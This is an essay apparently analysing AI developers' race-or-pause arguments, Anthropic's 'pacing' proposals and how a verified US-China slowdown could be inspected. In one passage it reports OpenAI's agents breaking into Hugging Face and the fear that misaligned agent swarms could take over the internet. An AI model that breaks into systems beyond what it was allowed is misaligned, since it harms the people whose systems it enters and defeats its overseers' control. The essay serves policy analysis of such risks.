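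A table of fixed numbers also can't show how one country's choice affects another's. Roussel and colleagues model this with two states, one ahead of the other, which each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs an amount *C*, which can be more than 1. The model has four possible results:

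- Both states race. This happens when they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, and especially when they are nearly level.
- Both pause, because *C* is so high that racing isn't worth it.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, but would otherwise race.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake.

Supporters of the leadership argument fear that a pause would end with the follower racing past the leader, and this can happen in the model. States in the model are also more willing to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage. When developers claim that the leader will dominate the world, they therefore make governments more eager to race. Their warnings about loss of control have the opposite effect, because they raise the *C* that governments have in mind.

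Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a stable moratorium are limited now but improving as people become more worried about AI. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but their model doesn't guarantee the result they would like, since both states race if *C* is low enough.

### Which positions are consistent

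The warnings and the leadership argument don't contradict each other in general. Each of these positions is consistent:

- Loss of control is almost certain with today's methods, so nobody should build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, and Tegmark believes something close to it about AGI.
- Loss of control is a serious risk that careful work can reduce, authoritarian control would be terrible, and rivals won't stop. Democracies should therefore keep building, but no faster than they need to. Amodei's position in late 2026 was roughly this.
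- Loss of control is very unlikely, so democracies should race. A person can hold this view without contradiction, but not while warning that loss of control is a serious danger.

Other combinations of claims are inconsistent. A developer can't say that perhaps nobody will be able to control superintelligence and also promise that everyone will be safe if a democracy builds it first. Nor can it call loss of control a serious risk and argue for maximum speed without asking how much the speed adds to that risk. If it says that a slowdown including China would be better than a race, it should be willing to give something up to make that slowdown possible.

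In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI asked for faster building and fewer rules without mentioning loss of control, although Altman had signed the extinction statement less than two years before. The omission isn't a contradiction, but it leaves the argument for speed incomplete, because loss of control is the main danger of speed.

### What the developers have said about the estimates

A position can be consistent and still be wrong. Whether this one is right depends mostly on four estimates: the chance of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed, how much a slower pace would reduce that chance, how bad authoritarian control of AI would be compared with losing control of it, and how much one company's work affects who leads.

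Developers have said the most about the chance of disaster. Scribner reports that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Musk at around 20%. In September 2026 a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). These figures estimate different things, since a catastrophe could also come from people misusing AI, and losing control of AI might not end in extinction. Hinton's own figure is 10% to 20%, but he says that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

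Amodei's range is wide enough to change how strongly the table favors building fast. The table uses a 25% chance of losing control, which puts building fast only slightly ahead of the slowdown. If the chance were 10%, building fast would score 0.83 and be clearly ahead.

Developers have said much less about how far a slower pace would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts "decisively and carefully", but his January essay doesn't estimate how much an extra year would improve them. Anthropic says that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, which implies that the company expects the added safety to outweigh the delayed benefits.

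Amodei writes that preventing a global totalitarian dictatorship should be one of the highest priorities, but he doesn't say whether such a dictatorship would be better or worse than losing control to AI. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the crucial disagreement was over which of these two dangers is greater, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. If that guess is roughly right, it would explain why he is willing to accept so much risk from building AI.

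Amodei believes that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, which implies that Anthropic's choice would barely change the chance of democratic control in the table. The difference between 90% and 30% applies to the democracies as a whole, so a single company can't use it to justify its own speed.

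## A verified slowdown that includes China

A company that slows down alone mostly changes who is in front, while an agreement binding every leading developer could slow them all without changing their order. In January 2026 Amodei saw no prospect of such an agreement, but by December he was willing to support a temporary halt if China also halted and others could verify it. His view of what Americans should do if China didn't join changed less. He thought they could use up some of their lead but must not let Chinese labs overtake them.

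### From January to September

In his January essay, Amodei relied on chip controls to provide time for caution until China could make enough advanced chips of its own. He ruled out slowing down much because others would go ahead regardless. thezvi took this as a commitment to racing.

On 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would have to meet several conditions:

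- Well-resourced labs in more than one country agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each lab can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

The conditions don't name China, but in practice they require it to take part, because Anthropic's *2028* paper had described China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing frontier AI. The conditions don't require an American lead, so two countries that were exactly level could meet them. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had called a lead over China a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states.

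Anthropic said only what it expected to do, which is weaker than a promise. The timing also invited suspicion. Days earlier, the company had reportedly filed to list its shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A freeze that began while Anthropic was ahead would also stop its competitors from catching up. But a company about to sell shares on the strength of its growth has a lot to lose by stopping.

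In September, Amodei asked for a slower pace without waiting for China, for two new reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

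His plan had three steps, which companies and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

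Amodei calls this "pacing". Companies would keep training models, but would take long enough to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead and would then run the misalignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If the projects escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily.

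Under this rule, democracies can delay only by as much as their lead, and they can use that lead only once. A lead of four to eight months would cover between a sixth and two thirds of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. He could try to lengthen the lead, and the same essay asked Washington to tighten controls on chips. But even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would only just cover the delay, leaving democracies with no lead.

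### What the companies committed themselves to

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei's essay by the evening of 12 September, the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace AI development.

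It was less clear what the leaders had agreed to. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment observed that the industry still had no standard for what counted as paced development. It might mean limiting what models can do, compute, or the share of a company's resources that goes into new models instead of serving customers. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could also be an obstacle.

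Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race. This is a good argument for a law, which Amodei also wanted, but not against slowing down. If anything, a leading company that asks to be slowed is easier to believe than one in fourth place.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress to impose the same kind of restraint on all its competitors (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). Six weeks is roughly a sixth to a third of the American lead, but Anthropic's delay alone shortens that lead by much less. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic and keeps going, the lead shrinks by a month at most. A law that delayed every American company by six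 weeks would shorten the lead by the full six weeks, so it would better test how much of the lead Americans are willing to give up.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development more when development is faster. Suppose that each generation of models takes 90 days to build and that work on the next one can't start during the wait. The wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by 13%. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by 32%, and if AI shortened it to a week, the wait would slow progress by two thirds. In practice a company could do other useful work during the wait. But a rule like this would interfere little with today's pace and much more with runaway self-improvement, which Amodei says he wants a speed limit to prevent.

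In the November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supported three bills to restrain China. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced chips to be able to confirm their location.

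Six days later, on 6 December, Amodei made an exception to his opposition to a pause. He wrote on X that the American industry shouldn't pause alone, but could do so as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also doubted such an agreement would last.

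He thought another kind of slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and constrain China with export controls and better security, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

That kind of slowdown wouldn't require a treaty or inspectors, because each side would slow down for its own reasons. But it depends on what the Party is afraid of. Its 2023 chatbot rules covered services offered to the public and exempted companies that only did research. A government worried about what its citizens might read can restrict products without restricting laboratories, and the laboratories are what matter for loss of control. Either side could also speed up again at any time without breaking a promise.

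### What inspectors could detect

Verification is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic pointed out in June. Their inputs, mainly chips and electricity, have many other uses. A developer that secretly kept going while the others paused could take the lead, so the incentive to cheat is strong.

The largest training runs still use enough chips and power to be detected. One of the largest known in 2025 would take about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^21 in a hundred days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 145,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes. Satellites can see a site that large, and its electricity use would appear in the power company's records.

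Seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, though. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys checks that a country can carry out alone and checks that need its rival's help. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Check | Needs the rival's consent? | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | No | Large data centres | What the chips are doing |
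| Records of chip production and sales | Partly | Chips that a country hasn't declared | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Chips that report their location | Partly | Chips that have moved | Older chips and tampering |
| Inspectors inside data centres | Yes | The number of chips and how they are connected | Sites nobody has declared |
| Logs of what the chips have computed | Yes | Forbidden training on declared chips | Work on other chips |
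| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Secret projects | Small, loyal teams |

In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit worked out one way to keep such logs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would later have to show that its declared training would produce those fingerprints. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of a country's declared chips were training a secret model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

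This works only for chips that the inspectors know about. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips smuggled into China would be enough for between two and eleven training runs of the size above. A treaty would have to begin with a count, and China would find it hard to declare smuggled chips while the United States was prosecuting the smugglers. The treaty would probably need to include an amnesty, which supporters of stricter export controls would be reluctant to offer.

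The kind of slowdown Amodei prefers may also be harder to verify than a complete stop. If a country agreed to shut down its largest data centres, satellites could detect whether they were still hot. Under a pacing agreement, the data centres would keep running, and inspectors would have to work out how much of their activity was development. AI agents doing research look much like AI agents serving customers, since in both cases the chips are running a finished model. An inspector who could rule out a giant training run might still miss the automated research that alarmed Amodei in September.

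Leicht and Singer say that the science of verification is at an early stage and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

### The missile treaty and MIRI's draft

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty also let the United States keep inspectors at the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union at the gates of one at Magna in Utah, for 13 years to check what came out.

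The treaty was easier to verify than an AI agreement would be in at least two ways. A banned missile has no civilian use, so finding even one proved cheating, whereas the same chip can train a forbidden model or do ordinary work such as translation. The treaty also banned the whole class of missiles, so inspectors didn't have to judge whether a country was building them too quickly.

Anthropic says such arrangements took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." The INF negotiations took only six years, from 1981 to 1987, including more than a year when the Soviet side had walked out. But they followed a long history of arms control, during which the Soviet Union had nearly always refused inspections on its own territory. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty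 in 2019. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, an agreement that takes five years to deal with a suspected violation would be useless.

The most detailed draft of an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead. It works roughly as follows:

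- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 are allowed under supervision.
- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, must move them to declared sites where inspectors can monitor them.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- People can go on using existing AI models.
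- Members may use sanctions, sabotage and ultimately force against a dangerous project.

The cap is low, about a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates the original GPT-4 took. At the speed assumed earlier, about 290 chips could reach it in a hundred days, and those would fit in an ordinary office building. This is why the limit on unmonitored chips is so strict. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap.

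The ban on research is meant to address the fact that a fixed cap gets looser as methods improve. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for training by a factor of about four each year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, then after three years 10^24 operations would achieve what 6.4 × 10^25 do now, which is about three times the computation used to train GPT-4. But research is much harder to police than chips. It can be done on a whiteboard, and both governments would have to forbid their own scientists to work on certain ideas.

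MIRI's draft is therefore easier to verify than Amodei's pacing where hardware is concerned, but it would require far more of the countries that signed it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would obviously accept those terms. Amodei doesn't think that, and he would also lose the medical benefits that brought him into the field. A weaker agreement might suit him better, such as one that limited only the largest training runs for a year or two, since those need the data centres that are hardest to hide.

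### Whether to lead first or negotiate first

A good argument for Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead is that such a lead makes imperfect verification safer for the United States. Suppose both countries stop while the United States is 24 months ahead, and Americans discover six months later that China has been cheating. The United States is still 18 months ahead and can start again. If its lead had been only four months, China could have overtaken it before the cheating was discovered.

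An American lead makes the agreement safer for the United States but more dangerous for China, which would also have to sign it. If the United States cheated for six months, China would be 30 months behind instead of 24, with little hope of recovering. The larger the lead, the more China would have to trust American promises and the more intrusive the inspections it would need.

Critics think seeking the lead also damages the talks. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window", and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became durable. thezvi, who supports export controls, doubts that describing the situation in aggressively adversarial terms leads to good outcomes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches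 something like AGI first wins, a belief that leaves little to negotiate about. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence about China to religious dogma, because the company seems unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

The historical evidence for Anthropic's claim is mixed. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. It tested its first bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces in 1972, when those forces were roughly equal.

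A country in the lead may also see less reason to negotiate. Around 1970 the United States was ahead in putting several separately aimed warheads on one missile. It deployed these missiles instead of seeking a ban, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

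The INF Treaty is a better precedent for Anthropic's argument. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first ones arrived in 1983. Four years later, it agreed to a total ban on this class of missile. Supporters of NATO's decision say the deployment gave Moscow a reason to bargain, while others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power after the walkout. But NATO was responding to missiles the Soviet Union had already deployed and was willing to scrap its own, which is different from negotiating while keeping a large lead.

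The two sides can start talking before they settle the question. Center for American Progress researchers argued that an official dialogue planned for September should address loss of control and begin to discuss pacing. They didn't expect a treaty, but thought it "far more foolish" not to explore the opportunity. Work on verification can also start early, as Ryan recommends, since both sides will need it whoever is ahead. He wants methods that work when trust is low, and a body that has authority over the most dangerous systems and is seen as legitimate beyond any one coalition.

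Export controls are a harder problem. If Washington will keep them whatever China does, it can't offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. Amodei could reasonably say that chips are too dangerous to bargain with, since China would keep any it had already received if the agreement collapsed. But then the main thing Washington has left to offer is a slowdown of American labs, and that has to be enough to persuade China to accept inspections.

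### Washington, Beijing and London

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that it would help China. They are largely right about a long pause by the United States alone, and Amodei agrees. The argument is much less convincing against a modest slowdown, because Chinese labs partly depend on copying American models. *America First*, an article in an online newsletter, speculates that coordination between American labs might slow Chinese open models too and so preserve the American lead. Companies could also release their models more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would protect the lead, but it wouldn't do much about loss of control, because a model can escape from the lab before its release.

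If an agreement is verified, the objection has to be that China would cheat without anyone noticing. This is a serious worry because the available checks have weaknesses. But an agreement that China could break only on a small scale might still be better for the United States than no agreement, which would leave China free to do as it likes.

In September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His administration did more than these remarks suggest. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which helps the two governments avoid misreading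 an accident but doesn't slow AI development in either country. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

Beijing's first reaction to the September essay was hostile. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

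Xiang describes Amodei's position correctly, but the position isn't incoherent. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and the two sides still signed arms treaties. Those treaties, however, didn't limit the technology the embargo was meant to deny. To reach an AI agreement, China would have to accept limits on computing from a country that was already limiting its computing.

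Singer thinks Beijing's rejection reflects the rivalry between the two countries more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Official Chinese publications have warned about loss of control, which makes this plausible. These warnings also suggest that Beijing might be more receptive to an offer from someone other than an American company, or from outside the United States.

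On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact avoids the main weakness of a coalition of democracies, which is that it leaves China out. But G20 members decide by consensus, and their agreements are not normally binding. None of the compact's four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. If it succeeded, the compact would be most useful for getting both countries used to disclosure and outside checks, which a later slowdown would need.

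### When the lead runs out

The revised position removes much of the conflict between Amodei's warnings and his policy. The lead over China allows enough time to solve the dangerous problems if they take only a few months, and a slowdown that includes China could last longer than the lead.

He seems to expect the hard case, in which making AI safe takes longer than the lead lasts and China keeps going. His September rule implies that American companies should then continue before they have made their AI safe. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He has given no clear answer for the case between these, in which safe AI is achievable but takes longer than eight months.

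Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei's writing, which fears that AI in general will escape control but assumes that the Chinese state will keep control of its AI. This is slightly unfair, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment, but he doesn't seem to draw the consequence. If China couldn't control its AI, it couldn't use it to dominate anyone. Falling behind China would therefore harm democracies least if AI proved uncontrollable, which is also when slowing down would matter most.

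Letting China go first would still be unsafe, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from an American laboratory. But how much to slow down should depend on how much danger each extra month removes and how likely a Chinese lab is to keep control of what it builds. Neither can be inferred from the length of the lead, so the lead is the wrong measure to use.

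"We should try" could mean a lot or very little. The chance of success may be low, but an attempt needn't take many resources. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a start, but China is unlikely to trust an American organisation whose audience is mainly in San Francisco, and Washington is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a company that works for US intelligence agencies. A serious attempt would need inspectors whom both governments accept and a trial of their methods at one data centre in each country. Amodei would also need to say what he would offer China in exchange for its agreement, since so far he has mostly described what China would have to give up.
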